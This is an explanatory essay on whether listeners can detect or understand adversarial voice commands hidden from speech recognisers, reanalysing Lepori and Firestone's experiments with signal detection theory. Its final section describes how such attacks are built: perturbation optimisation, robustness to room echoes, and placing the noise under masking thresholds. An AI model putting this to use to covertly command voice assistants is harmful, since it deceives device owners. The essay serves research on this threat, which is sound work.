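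Abdullah and colleagues also put their clips online and encourage readers to compare them with the 2016 clips. That comparison can't replace a test either, because the paper prints the phrases, and knowing them changes what a reader hears.

### From failed transcription to an unnoticed attack

These studies matter for security because of a chain of reasoning that leads from the transcripts to a victim who suspects nothing. Nobody sets it out in full, but each link appears somewhere in the papers on these attacks:

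1. People cannot write down what the clip says.
2. So they do not understand it.
3. So they do not hear speech in it.
4. So they will not notice an attack.

The data support the first statement well for white-box commands, since two teams tested different phrases on different listeners and almost nobody could write them down. For mangled commands, the result depends on the phrase. In the 2016 study, listeners got the meaning right in roughly a quarter of their answers for "OK Google" and "turn on airplane mode", but in nearly all of their answers for "call 911".

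Listeners who can't write down a phrase may still have understood part of it. To write it down, they have to identify every word unaided and feel sure enough to commit to an answer. Lepori and Firestone compare this with patients whose visual cortex is damaged. Some of these patients cannot say which way a line points, yet answer correctly when they have to choose between horizontal and vertical. Similarly, when listeners had two words to choose from to finish a phrase, they picked the right one more often than chance. Knowledge too faint to write down may often be too faint to act on, but the listener who wrote nonsense ending in "dot com" had picked up something quite usable.

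People can also hear a sound as speech without understanding it. In the 2015 test, a person who wrote "ho hee hoo ha" had apparently heard a voice making vowels, though the instructions had said there would be speech. Carlini and colleagues evidently saw that transcription scores could not show whether listeners heard speech, since they designed a separate study to test this, but that study has the problem of the skipped clips.

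None of the transcription tests measured whether people would notice a command while doing something else. Every listener was paid to listen to strange audio, and none was busy with another task when a nearby phone began to act by itself. Vaidya and colleagues assume that even quiet offices have occasional electronic noises that people can't identify and almost always ignore. That sounds plausible for a one-second burst. To test it, researchers would have to play the commands near people who were busy and had a phone beside them, then see who looked up or checked the screen.

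## Can listeners tell that the sound is speech?

Most listeners in the 2016 study wrote nothing for the hidden command between two spoken phrases. They may have heard no speech in it, or heard a hint of speech and thought it too weak to mention.

### Why people report less than they hear

People who describe a sound freely have to decide what to mention and in how much detail. Lepori and Firestone point out that this depends on what stood out, what people think the experimenter wants, and how much effort they want to make.

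Research on other abilities has found similar gaps. People who can't predict the path of a ball released from a swing may still put a cup in the right place to catch it. People who misremember where they saw an object can do better than chance on a second guess.

Georgeson raises the same problem for patients with damage to the visual cortex in *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of teaching notes for psychology postgraduates. A patient's answer to the yes-or-no question "were you aware of it?" depends partly on how sure the patient wants to be before saying yes. Answers to "did you hear speech?" also depend partly on how sure the listener wants to be.

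### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a listener can tell speech from noise and how speech-like a sound must seem before the listener calls it speech. It assumes that how speech-like a sound seems varies from one hearing of the same sound to the next. Speech seems more speech-like than noise on average, but the two ranges overlap.

The listener sets a level, called the criterion, and says "speech" whenever an impression is above it. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression of speech and the average impression of noise, measured in standard deviations. A listener with a d′ of 0 can't tell speech from noise.

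Both quantities come from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of speech clips that the listener calls speech. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other clips that the listener also calls speech. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z gives the point on a bell curve below which a given proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The criterion, C, is 0 for a listener with no bias and positive for one reluctant to say "speech".

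Imagine two listeners who each hear 1,000 speech clips and 1,000 clips of noise:

| | Relaxed listener | Cautious listener |
|---|---|---|
| Speech clips called speech | 69% | 16% |
| Noise clips called speech | 31% | 2.3% |
| Correct overall | 69% | 57% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 |

The cautious listener fails to report 84% of the speech clips but separates speech from noise as well as the other listener does. Showing this requires the false-alarm rate, which can only be measured if the test includes noise clips. Without them, the cautious listener would seem to hear almost no speech.

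Percent correct can also hide a difference in sensitivity. In an imaginary example from Georgeson, doctors and a computer program both classify 80% of X-rays correctly. The doctors find 80% of the tumours and wrongly flag 20% of the healthy X-rays. The program finds 98% and wrongly flags 38%. The program's d′ is 2.36 and the doctors' is 1.68, so the program distinguishes tumours from healthy X-rays better, although it is much more biased towards classifying an X-ray as showing a tumour.

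Two-alternative forced choice tests largely avoid the problem of caution. The listener hears two clips, only one of which is speech, and has to say which one it is. Listeners don't have to decide how speech-like a clip must be to count as speech, because they only pick the one that sounds more like speech. Some people may favour the left or right button, but if the clips appear in random positions, this habit can only lower their scores.

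Comparing two clips is also easier than judging one, since the listener has twice as much to go on. The two impressions differ by d′ on average. Both of them vary, so the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one alone. If P is the proportion of correct choices, then

d′ = √2 × z(P)

This formula makes it possible to compare scores from the two kinds of test.

### How the 2022 study worked

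Lepori and Firestone recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of their five experiments. They preregistered all five, filing their hypotheses, designs, sample sizes, exclusion rules and planned analyses in advance. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report the one that looks best.

The first two experiments used 54 clips of common sayings, quotations and sequences, such as "laughter is the best medicine", "we have nothing to fear but fear itself" and the numbers from one to twelve. The clips were made with the 2016 white-box code, and the phrases were meant to be about as familiar as "take a picture" and "text 12345" from the 2016 study. Listeners were not told the phrases in advance.

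The researchers also needed sounds that were not English but resembled the clips in other ways, so they played each clip backwards. A reversed clip has the same length, overall loudness and mix of frequencies as the original.

The experimenters told listeners that a robot had hidden English messages in exactly half of the clips. Before starting, each person heard part of a Bach cello suite and could continue only if they identified it as music, from a list that also included traffic and clapping. Five trials played a plain tone, and listeners had to click "Right" in response. A single mistake on these trials excluded a person from the analysis. Someone clicking at random would pass all five about 3% of the time.

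### Experiment 1: which of the two is speech?

In Experiment 1, listeners heard each clip and its reversed copy, placed randomly on the screen, and chose the one that contained English. They could replay both before answering. The analysis covered 56 of the 100 people, who chose correctly 70.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The result held across most listeners and clips. Of the 56 listeners, 52 were right more often than wrong, and 51 of the 54 clips drew more right answers than wrong ones. Lepori and Firestone did not preregister these counts and advise caution about them. A listener who got 28 of the 54 pairs right counts as above chance, though a pure guesser would do at least that well about 45% of the time. Still, if everyone had been guessing, only about half the listeners would have scored above chance, whereas 93% of them did.

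Accuracy varied widely between listeners. The paper's effect size implies a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points between individual scores, while chance alone would produce only about 6 over 54 trials. Some listeners were probably close to guessing, while others got more than 80% right.

Excluding 44 of 100 people is a lot, but Lepori and Firestone say that all their results stay statistically significant with everyone included. They also repeated the experiment with extra reminders about the tone, which left 73 listeners in the analysis, and the score fell to 63.8%. Two random groups of this size would usually differ by less than this drop of almost seven points. The first run may have kept only the most careful people, and the reminders may have let less attentive people stay in the second. The first run's 70.6% is probably on the high side for online listeners in general. The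 two groups together average about 67%.

In another test, Lepori and Firestone used five clips that the 2016 team had made and posted online. They trimmed the silence at the end of the clips, amplified them, and recruited 100 new people from Prolific, another site for online studies. The 83 listeners in the analysis chose correctly 68.9% of the time, so the result does not depend on the new clips or on sayings like "laughter is the best medicine". But five clips are a small sample of what the code can produce, and the extra volume may have helped listeners a little.

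### Experiment 2: one clip at a time

A listener can pick the more speechlike of two clips even if neither sounds much like speech. Lepori and Firestone noted this, and also that a real victim has no reversed copy for comparison. In Experiment 2 they therefore played the 54 clips and the 54 reversed copies one at a time, and listeners labelled each as speech or not.

The 83 people in the analysis were right 62.2% of the time. They correctly labelled 63.0% of the forward clips and 61.5% of the reversed ones. About 91% of them were right more often than wrong.

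The reversed clips are a check on whether listeners were simply inclined to hear speech everywhere. Such listeners would have done well on the forward clips and badly on the reversed ones. Listeners called 38.5% of the reversed clips speech, which is a lot of false alarms, but well below the 63% for forward clips.

The instructions probably explain why the two scores are so close. Listeners who believe that half of the clips contain English will try to say "speech" about half of the time, and these listeners said it for 51% of the clips. The instructions don't explain why they did better than chance, because listeners couldn't use them to work out which clips contained English. But the instructions did determine how readily listeners said "speech", and gave them a reason to search each clip for English. Someone sitting near a phone doesn't have this information or a reason to listen for English.

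The instructions also make the experiment a weaker answer to the worry about Experiment 1. Over 108 trials, listeners can learn the range of sounds and sort the more speechlike half into one category, even if no clip sounds much like speech to them. The 63% therefore doesn't measure the share of clips that people would have taken for speech without being told to look for it.

### What the scores amount to

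Lepori and Firestone report percentages and don't give d′. The values below are new calculations from their group averages:

| Test | Listeners analysed | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, pairs | 56 | 70.6% | 0.77 |
| Repeat of Experiment 1, pairs | 73 | 63.8% | 0.50 |
| Five clips from 2016, pairs | 83 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Experiment 2, single clips | 83 | 62.2% | 0.62 |

For Experiment 1, z(0.706) is 0.54, and multiplying by √2 gives 0.77. For Experiment 2, the hit rate is 0.630 and the false-alarm rate is 0.385, so

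d′ = z(0.630) − z(0.385) = 0.33 − (−0.29) = 0.62

The criterion in Experiment 2 comes out at −0.02, or practically no leaning either way.

These figures are rough, but they help in comparing the two experiments. Because z rises faster as scores move away from 50%, a d′ calculated from a group average tends to be a little lower than the average of the listeners' own values. A listener with a d′ of 0.77 would be expected to score about 65% on single clips, so the change of task accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall from 70.6% to 62.2% when listeners heard clips singly. The fall therefore does not by itself show that they had relied heavily on the comparison. The two runs of the pair test combined give a d′ of 0.61, almost exactly the value from Experiment 2.

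A d′ of 0.62 means that listeners can only weakly tell forward clips from reversed ones. The two bell curves overlap by about three-quarters. At the rates from Experiment 2, a listener who heard 1,000 forward clips and 1,000 reversed ones would call 630 of the forward clips and 385 of the reversed clips speech. So 62% of the "speech" answers would be right, in a test where half of the clips contain speech. Hidden commands would be far rarer in daily life, so a larger share of the "speech" answers would be false alarms.

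Listeners in the 2016 study could have heard as much as those in 2022 but been more cautious about responding. In the 2016 study, 24% of listeners tried to write down the hidden command. If people with the same d′ of 0.62 said "speech" for only 24% of adversarial clips, they would say it for about 9% of reversed clips, and their criterion would be about 1. Moving the criterion from 0 to 1 would therefore be enough to lower the rate from 63% to 24%. The comparison is loose, because trying to write down words is not the same as saying "speech", and no one measured false alarms in the 2016 study.

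The averages also fit another explanation, that listeners hear a syllable or word clearly in some clips and nothing useful in the rest. If they heard a syllable or word clearly in 41% of the pairs in Experiment 1 and guessed on the others, they would score about 70.6%. A similar calculation for Experiment 2 puts the share of clips at 40%, if listeners who heard nothing useful said "speech" as often as they did for reversed clips. The difference matters for security because a faint impression of a voice is easier to ignore than one clear "nine". Confidence ratings after each answer would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper reports only listeners' choices.

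### The trouble with playing sound backwards

Listeners might have achieved these results without recognizing the sound as speech. Natural sounds, including many speech sounds, tend to start suddenly and fade slowly, as a slammed door or a plucked string does. Played backwards, they swell and then stop abruptly. Someone could do well in both experiments by picking the clip with the more natural starts and endings, without knowing that it contained a voice.

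In a 2020 preprint, Lepori and Firestone described the forward and reversed clips as "perfectly matched" on many simple properties of sound. In the journal version, they called the clips "fairly minimal pairs" and cited research on how forward and reversed sounds differ. They also conceded that listeners may have used sudden attacks and slow decays to tell the clips apart.

The code builds each clip frame by frame from beginning to end, which could leave small clicks or spikes that sound different in reverse. These might give listeners another cue, one that has nothing to do with speech. The paper doesn't describe a check for them.

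Listeners also had to tell which kind of clip was English. The next trial began as soon as they had answered, and the paper mentions no feedback, so someone who heard only a difference between the two kinds would have had to guess. About half of such listeners would have guessed wrong and scored well below 50%, but only four of the 56 people in Experiment 1 scored 50% or lower. Whatever cue they used, it led nearly all of them to choose correctly more often than not. A strange click from the code is unlikely to do that, but natural attacks and decays could, because everyone has a lifetime's experience of sounds running forwards.

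Reversal can also make listeners seem worse at recognizing speech than they are. Ordinary speech played backwards still sounds like a voice, though not like English. If adversarial clips keep some of that voice-like quality, a listener might hear a voice in both versions and be unable to say which one is English. That person would score 50% despite easily recognizing the sound as speech. These experiments therefore don't measure how well people can tell adversarial speech from a fan, static or a badly tuned radio, which is closer to what a phone's owner would have to do.

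Clips of steady noise with the same mix of frequencies would also show whether people can tell adversarial speech from an ordinary hiss. For another comparison, the same code could make clips from parts of phonemes in random order. These clips would contain no English, but they would run forwards and probably have the same stray clicks. If listeners could still tell the real phrases from these clips, neither attack and decay nor the clicks would be a likely explanation.

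In their remaining three experiments, Lepori and Firestone played every clip forwards, and listeners had to use the words in it to choose an answer.

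## Can listeners understand what is said?

### Finishing a familiar phrase

In Experiment 3, Lepori and Firestone took sayings such as "it is no use crying over spilled milk", dropped the last word, and made new adversarial clips of the rest. After playing a clip, the listener saw two buttons. One showed the missing word ("milk") and the other showed the last word of another phrase in the set ("medicine"). Someone who had noticed only that the clip contained a voice would have no reason to prefer either button.

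The 70 people in the analysis chose the right word 67.6% of the time. About 79% of them were right more often than wrong. Nineteen of the 20 phrases got more right answers than wrong ones, and the other got equal numbers of each.

The researchers chose these 20 phrases from the 54 in Experiment 2 because listeners had been most accurate at telling them from non-speech. That is reasonable for showing that people can understand some adversarial speech, but the score across all 54 phrases would probably be lower.

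Listeners could also succeed without understanding much. Lepori and Firestone acknowledge that hearing "crying" or "spilled" is enough to choose "milk". A listener might even choose correctly without recognising any word. Someone who sees "medicine" and "milk" may think of both sayings and pick the one whose length fits the clip, since "laughter is the best" has five syllables and "it is no use crying over spilled" has nine. The researchers drew the wrong options at random, so many pairs must have differed in length. Pairing phrases of equal length and similar rhythm would have removed this clue.

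Listeners could also work out some answers from the test's design. Each last word appeared exactly twice, once as the right option and once as the wrong one, so someone who had confidently matched "milk" to its phrase could reject it the next time without hearing anything. By a rough count, a listener who used this pattern perfectly could score 67.6% by understanding only about one phrase in five. The instructions didn't mention the pattern, and probably few people noticed it.

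In Experiment 3, people could replay a clip after seeing the two words, which may have helped them hear the phrase. Experiment 4 therefore hid the words until the clip had finished. The 77 new listeners in the analysis scored 67.8%, practically the same as in Experiment 3. They could still replay the clip once the words appeared, so the researchers had planned to analyze separately the trials on which a listener played it only once. The score on those trials was 69.8%.

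That looks like a slight improvement, but listeners chose when to replay a clip. They may have replayed mainly the clips that puzzled them, leaving the easier ones in the single-play group. Only 70 of the 77 listeners had any single-play trials, and the reported effect sizes imply that scores on these trials varied more between people (a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, against 16 for all trials), so many listeners probably contributed only a few. The 69.8% is good evidence that people can do the task after one hearing, but weak evidence on whether a second hearing helps.

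### Answering spoken sums

Listeners can recognize a saying from a single word, so Lepori and Firestone used arithmetic problems in Experiment 5. Each clip contained a problem such as "six minus two", and the buttons showed the right answer and a wrong one. The instructions told listeners to expect an addition or a subtraction with two numbers from zero to nine. There were 20 problems, with each number from 0 to 9 the right answer to one addition and one subtraction.

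The 80 people in the analysis chose the right answer 64.6% of the time. About 82% of them were right more often than wrong, and as a group they chose more right answers than wrong ones on 18 of the 20 sums.

Solving a spoken sum and choosing the answer from a set of buttons is easier than the researchers suggest. They argue that a listener has to understand every word, since one misheard word changes the answer, and they call the task nearly equivalent to free transcription, apart from the smaller choice of words. But a person who hears "six minus two" as "six minus three" gets 3. If the buttons show 4 and 9, that person has a good reason to choose 4, or at least to listen again.

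Lepori and Firestone considered one way listeners could succeed without hearing the whole sum. With single-digit numbers, six different subtractions give 4, but only "nine minus zero" gives 9. A listener who hears only "minus" should therefore choose the smaller option, and one who hears only "plus" should choose the larger. The researchers separately analyzed the trials on which this strategy gives the wrong answer, namely additions where the smaller option is right and subtractions where the larger option is right. Listeners scored 67.8% on these trials, so the strategy can't explain their success.

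The habit of choosing the smaller option would hardly have helped anyone in this experiment. The answers to the ten subtractions were 0 to 9, once each. If the wrong options were also spread evenly over 0 to 9, the smaller option was right only about half the time. The control is more useful in accounting for listeners who hear the operation and one of the numbers.

The table uses the example sum "six minus two" to show the best choice for listeners who catch different parts of it, for each of two pairs of buttons. With the first pair, the trial is a control because the right answer is the larger option.

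| What the listener hears | Buttons 4 and 1 (control trial) | Buttons 4 and 8 (other trial) |
|---|---|---|
| "… minus …" | leans towards 1, wrong | leans towards 4, right |
| "six minus …" | 4 and 1 both possible, has to guess | 8 impossible, chooses 4, right |
| "six … two" | 1 impossible, chooses 4, right | 4 and 8 both possible, has to guess |
| "six minus two" | right | right |

In the first two rows, the listener does no better than guessing on the control trial, and the same is true of control trials in general. People scored 67.8% on these trials, so they must often have had more information than the operation and one number.

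But on a control trial, a listener who hears both numbers and misses the operation can always work out the answer. If they hear "six … two", the answer must be 4 or 8. If the problem is a subtraction, the wrong option is less than 4, so only 4 fits. If it is an addition, the wrong option is greater than 8, so only 8 fits. The control therefore excludes every trial on which a listener who knew both numbers would also have needed the operation.

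Even among the other trials, few require listeners to hear the operation, so the experiment mainly tests whether people can hear two numbers. Each problem has nine possible wrong answers from 0 to 9, and at most one of them is the result of the other operation. If the researchers drew wrong answers evenly from that range, hearing both numbers was enough on at least eight trials out of nine.

Listeners can sometimes answer correctly after hearing only one of the two numbers. The only addition of these numbers that gives 0 is "zero plus zero", and the only subtraction that gives 9 is "nine minus zero". Both must have been in the set, and both always count as control trials. Someone who hears "zero" in the first and presses 0, or hears "nine" in the second and presses 9, is right without doing any arithmetic. The average listener had about ten control trials, so these two sums made up roughly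 a fifth of them. Someone who hears "nine" in "nine minus five" and presses 9 instead of 4 is wrong, but that is not a control trial.

Listeners scored 67.8% on control trials and, if those were half of the total, only about 61% on the rest. Oddly, they apparently did better where a guess from the operation would have misled them. Both of the shortcuts just described would produce a difference in that direction, so they may help explain the gap, but it could also come partly from chance or from a few clips that happened to be clear. Lepori and Firestone have published their data, so anyone could check how listeners did on the two special sums.

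A stricter version of the experiment would always include the other operation's answer, so that the choices for "six minus two" included 4 and 8. Another would pair each correct answer with the one a listener would get by mishearing one number. The experiment is good evidence that people can pick out numbers in adversarial speech, but not that they understood every word. It is stronger evidence than the phrase tests because the length of the clip is little help in choosing a number.

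### How much of the score is guessing

A listener who hears nothing useful will still press the right one of two buttons half the time. The usual correction assumes that on each trial a person either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If k is the share of trials on which the listener knows, then

score = k + (1 − k)/2

and so

k = 2 × score − 1

For the sums, k is 2 × 0.646 − 1, or about 0.29. Under this assumption, people knew the answer on 29% of trials and guessed on the other 71%, getting half of those right.

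| Test | Listeners | Correct | Known, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word (Experiment 3) | 70 | 67.6% | 35% |
| Missing word, options after the clip (Experiment 4) | 77 | 67.8% | 36% |
| The same, single-play trials only | 70 | 69.8% | 40% |
| Sums (Experiment 5) | 80 | 64.6% | 29% |
| Sums, control trials only | 80 | 67.8% | 36% |

The assumption matters a great deal. Someone who half-hears a "six" may lean towards one button without knowing the answer. If every clip gave every listener a slight lean of this kind, worth 64.6% on each trial, the overall score would be the same and nobody would ever have known an answer. So 29% is the most that people can have known for certain, and also the smallest share of trials on which they can have had something useful to go on. (This takes for granted that no clip regularly led people to the wrong button.)

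The transcription test helps decide between these two explanations. Lepori and Firestone asked people to write down five adversarial clips, one sum and four sayings, and almost none of the answers were right. If people could have written down 29% of the sums, about 6% of all the transcriptions should have been right even if nobody understood the sayings. The sum in this test may have been unusually hard. If it wasn't, most of the people who solved sums in Experiment 5 either didn't make out the full wording or could do so only because they knew to expect a sum.

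### The number of possible messages

The main objection to comparing 64.6% with 0% is that the listeners chose from very different numbers of possible answers. People find the same word in the same noise harder to recognise when more words are possible, as the psychologists Miller, Heise and Lichten showed in a classic 1951 study. In that study, putting the words in a sentence, which rules out many alternatives, raised listeners' scores by up to 30 percentage points at some noise levels.

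People who test radios and other speech equipment have to allow for the number of possible messages. If the only messages are "yes" and "no", they can expect scores near 100%, though guessing alone would give 50%. With the ten digits they can expect more than 90%, and guessing would give 10%. Some standard tests always offer six words to choose from, partly because listeners then need less practice. These scores are useful for comparing equipment on the same test, but they don't show what percentage of ordinary conversation a person would understand.

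Signal detection theory makes it possible to estimate how large the effect could be here. Suppose a clip seems to fit each possible message to some degree, and the listener picks the one that fits best. The right message fits better on average, by d′ standard deviations, but a wrong one sometimes happens to fit better still. With m possible messages, the chance of picking the right one is

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

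Here x is how well the right message seems to fit on a given hearing, and φ gives how likely each value of x is. Φ(x) is the chance that a particular wrong message fits less well than x. It is raised to the power m − 1 because the right message must fit better than all m − 1 wrong ones.

Treating the two buttons in Experiment 5 as two possible messages, a score of 64.6% corresponds to a d′ of 0.53. The same listener, hearing just as well, would then get these scores with longer lists:

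| Possible messages | By luck alone | With d′ of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% |
| 10 | 10% | 21% |
| 110 | 0.9% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The third row is the number of sums that could have appeared in Experiment 5 (55 additions and 55 subtractions, with answers from 0 to 9). Lepori and Firestone mention these 110 possibilities to show that listeners couldn't easily know what they were supposed to hear. That is true, but listeners didn't have to name one of the 110. On this estimate, a listener told to expect a sum and asked to type it out would be right about 3% of the time.

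These figures are rough because the model treats all wrong messages as equally unlike the right one, whereas "six minus two" is closer to "six minus three" than "zero plus nine" is. It also ignores the possibility that some clips are clear and others unintelligible. Still, it shows that a listener who hears equally well in both tests could score 65% when given two options and close to 0% when given none.

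The 2022 experiments count against the broader conclusion that people hear nothing but noise, but they don't overturn the 2016 result for free transcription, which Lepori and Firestone reproduced. The two researchers claim only that listeners can decipher these clips under certain conditions. Their scores don't show that people understand about two-thirds of adversarial speech.

Computed measures of clarity have the same problem. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) recreated hidden commands of the 2016 kind and of the 2019 kind, which scrambles existing recordings, and scored them with short-time objective intelligibility, a formula that compares a distorted recording with the clean original. The average score was above 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and the survey concludes that people may be able to make out some of the words. The score was computed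 without any listeners, and it doesn't account for how many messages a listener is considering. The survey describes these attacks as needing no detailed knowledge of the recogniser, so its clips are probably closer to the mangled commands than to the white-box ones in the 2022 study.

### Real commands also come from a limited set

Lepori and Firestone have a good reply to the objection about set size. Useful commands tend to contain words like "call", "browse" and "unlock", often followed by a few digits. They describe the numbers and two operations in Experiment 5 as closely analogous to an attack such as "dial 911", so on this view free transcription is the unrealistic test.

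The reply shows that 0% is too low as a general estimate of what an owner could understand, but not that two options are realistic. An owner isn't told that the command is either "dial 911" or one other phrase. With ten likely commands in mind, the listener in the table above would name the right one about a fifth of the time, and with 110 hardly ever. Many commands also contain a name, a web address or the text of a message, which an owner can't list in advance. An attacker who knew about the Miller, Heise and Lichten result could pick an unusual web address for that reason.

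Listeners in Experiment 5 also knew before the first clip that they would hear a sum, whereas an owner has to suspect the phone before knowing about phone commands can help them narrow down what was said. But realising that the noise was some kind of phone call is easier than choosing the right one of 110 sums, and it might be enough to make a person look at the screen. Researchers could measure this by telling people that they might hear phone commands, giving them no list, and asking after each clip what they think the phone would do.

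### Priming and sine-wave speech

Listeners can choose between messages more easily when they know how many are possible. Expecting a particular message can even change how the sound itself seems to them, an effect called priming. Much of the research on priming uses sine-wave speech.

A program makes sine-wave speech by tracking the formants in a recorded sentence and replacing each one with a pure tone that follows its frequency (Davis, *An Introduction to Sine-Wave Speech*). Only three or four whistles remain, without the hum of a voice, the hiss of an "s" or the pop of a "p".

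Remez, Rubin, Pisoni and Carrell reported the original listening experiments in *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981), using the sentence "Where were you a year ago?" in three tones. Listeners asked only what they heard mentioned "bad electronic music" or "radio interference", according to *Demos*, a web page from Haskins Laboratories, which developed the technique. When the researchers asked people to transcribe a strangely synthesised sentence, they readily reported the words. Listeners needed to know that they were hearing words, but not which words to expect.

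Listeners may not "readily" understand sine-wave speech. Tóth (2003), in *Sine-wave speech*, a post to a mailing list about hearing, reports that the 18 listeners in the original experiment got an average of 2.8 out of seven syllables right. When he tried a similar test on about ten people, only one or two could make out even one word. He also quotes a doctoral thesis saying that many studies first exclude people who can't hear sine-wave speech as speech, sometimes as many as 40%. By contrast, *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Speech Perception* reports that 16 young adults got about 87% of the key words right after very little training. The sentences were simple, such as "the clown had a funny face", and the researchers had checked the formants by hand. Results evidently depend a lot on practice, careful preparation and the choice of listeners.

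The change is greatest when people hear the ordinary recording first. The whistles then seem to turn into a clearly spoken sentence, an effect Davis calls "pop-out". The difference is reliable enough that *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* used sine-wave sentences that informed listeners would understand and uninformed ones would not.

*Susceptibility to auditory hallucinations is associated with spontaneous but not directed modulation* (Alderson-Day, Moffatt and colleagues, 2022) measured how much hearing the original recordings helps people detect speech in sine-wave versions. Sixty people heard 45 sine-wave sentences and 45 unintelligible imitations, which combined the pitch movements of the tones from one sentence with the loudness of another. Participants judged whether each one contained speech. They then heard the 45 original recordings and repeated the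 test.

| | Before the originals | After the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Real sentences called speech | 67.9% | 88.6% |
| Imitations called speech | 20.6% | 26.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.47 | 2.17 |
| Criterion (C) | 0.19 | −0.37 |

People became better at telling the real sentences from the imitations, so priming helped them pick up information that was in the sound. They also became more inclined to answer "speech" in general, and called more of the imitations speech than before. Someone who listens to an adversarial clip after reading its text is likely to show both effects, and can't easily tell how much of the new clarity comes from each. Part of the gain may also come from practice, because everyone took the test twice and no group repeated it without hearing the originals.

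Practice can help people understand distorted sentences they have never heard. Davis notes that people who play several sine-wave examples often find the next one easier. He and his colleagues tested this more carefully with noise-vocoded speech, which replaces the fine detail of a voice with bands of noise. People who had experienced pop-out with some sentences learned to understand new ones more quickly. As of 2007, Davis knew of no controlled experiment showing the same for sine-wave speech.

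Sine-wave speech also shows that a person can hear a sound as noise and hear words in it at the same time. In *On the Bistability of Sine Wave Analogues of Speech*, Remez, Pardo and colleagues asked 19 listeners to judge at once whether a particular tone was among the whistles and whether the whistles together made a printed word. The listeners did well at both. A person who describes an adversarial clip as a strange hiss may therefore be describing its sound accurately and still have caught a word or two.

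Sine-wave speech is only partly comparable to the white-box clips, because it keeps the formants of one real sentence at their natural speed and the clips do not. Priming may help listeners much less with the clips, or it may help more because they understand almost nothing at first. Playing listeners the clean version of each adversarial clip first would show which, but Lepori and Firestone describe no such test.

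### What priming could have done in the 2022 experiments

The first two experiments gave listeners no words to listen for, but the buttons in Experiment 3 could have helped them. Lepori and Firestone describe how someone might play a clip, understand nothing, and then see "milk" and "medicine" on the buttons. Few sayings end in "medicine", so the person might think of "laughter is the best medicine", replay the clip listening for that saying, and now hear it.

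This would still be a real achievement, because priming with two options can't raise a score above 50% unless the clip contains something that fits one option better than the other. In plain static, people might well "hear" a saying, but it would be the wrong one half the time. Priming does cast doubt on whether the listeners in Experiment 3 would have understood anything without the buttons.

Experiment 4 largely rules out the concern that people recognize the words only because they read them first and then listen for them. On single-play trials, people heard the clip once, before the words appeared, and still scored 69.8%. A person might still replay a short clip from memory and reinterpret it after seeing a word such as "medicine", though this is probably harder than doing it while the sound is playing.

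In Experiment 5, the buttons helped less with the wording. Eleven sums lead to any one answer, so two answers narrow the 110 possible sums to 22. The instructions probably helped more, because they told listeners to expect numbers and an addition or subtraction. That is closer to telling people that sine-wave whistles are a sentence than to playing them the original speech. The paper reports no separate score for sums that people played only once.

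Experiment 4 also doesn't rule out help from earlier trials. Lepori and Firestone's statement that listeners had no advance knowledge of which words they would hear is strictly true only at the beginning. Each last word appeared on two trials, so someone who saw "milk" as a wrong option on the third trial had a hint about a saying still to come. By the halfway point, a listener had seen most of the 20 last words. Listeners may also have got used to the distortion, as people do with vocoded speech.

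Scores on the first adversarial clip each person heard would avoid both problems. With 77 listeners, the average would be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell 68% from guessing. If the score started near 50% and climbed during the experiment, most of the understanding would have come from practice and from seeing the options. If it was already near 68% on the first clip, people could understand something of this kind of sound knowing only that it contained a familiar phrase.

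## Commands hidden in music, ordinary speech, nonsense words and ultrasound

Every clip in the 2022 experiments contained only the command. Other attacks put the command underneath a song or a spoken sentence, turn it into made-up words, or move it to frequencies too high for people to hear. Researchers have asked listeners quite different questions about these sounds, so a result for one kind is often weak evidence about another.

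### Adding a sound that changes the transcript

Most of these attacks use a perturbation, a small change to an ordinary recording. The attacker takes a recording x, such as a few seconds of music, and looks for a second sound v to add to it so that the recogniser outputs a chosen phrase l. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, write the basic problem as finding the v that makes this sum as small as possible:

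Loss(x + v, l) + ε‖v‖

The first term measures how far the recogniser's output is from the chosen phrase. The second, weighted by ε, measures the size of the added sound. A larger ε keeps the added sound quieter but makes it harder to get the recogniser to output the phrase.

Researchers usually describe the size of a perturbation with the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(power of the original / power of the added sound)

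At 20 decibels the added sound has 1% of the original's power, at 10 decibels it has 10%, and at 0 decibels the two have equal power.

The trade-off is harsher when the clip is played aloud, because loudspeakers and echoes alter a faint perturbation before it reaches the microphone. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) altered 1,000 audiobook clips to fool Lingvo, a neural recogniser. All of them worked as files, but none did once a program had added the echoes of a simulated room. The team then searched for changes that worked across many simulated rooms at once. These "robust" changes were louder, but about 63% of the clips succeeded in new simulated rooms, a good result given that Lingvo transcribed only 31% of unaltered sentences perfectly there.

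Yakura and Sakuma found the same trade-off with a real loudspeaker and a radio. They hid "ok google" in a Bach cello suite. The quietest added sound that worked on every play gave an SNR of 0.2 decibels, making it almost as strong as the cello. At 4.2 decibels, the added sound had about 38% of the cello's power and worked on seven or eight plays out of ten.

### Masking

Total power is a poor guide to what people hear, because a loud sound can hide a softer one at a nearby frequency. Audio compression relies on this effect, called masking, to discard sounds that nobody would notice. An attacker can use masking to decide where to put the noise.

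Qin and colleagues calculated a masking threshold for the original recording, at each frequency and in each stretch of about an eighth of a second. Sound below the threshold should be inaudible. They then replaced the penalty on overall size with a penalty at each frequency k:

max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here p(k) is the level of the added sound and θ(k) is the threshold, both in decibels. If the threshold is 50, an added sound at 45 gets no penalty and one at 53 gets a penalty of 3. The added sound can therefore be quite strong wherever the original is stronger.

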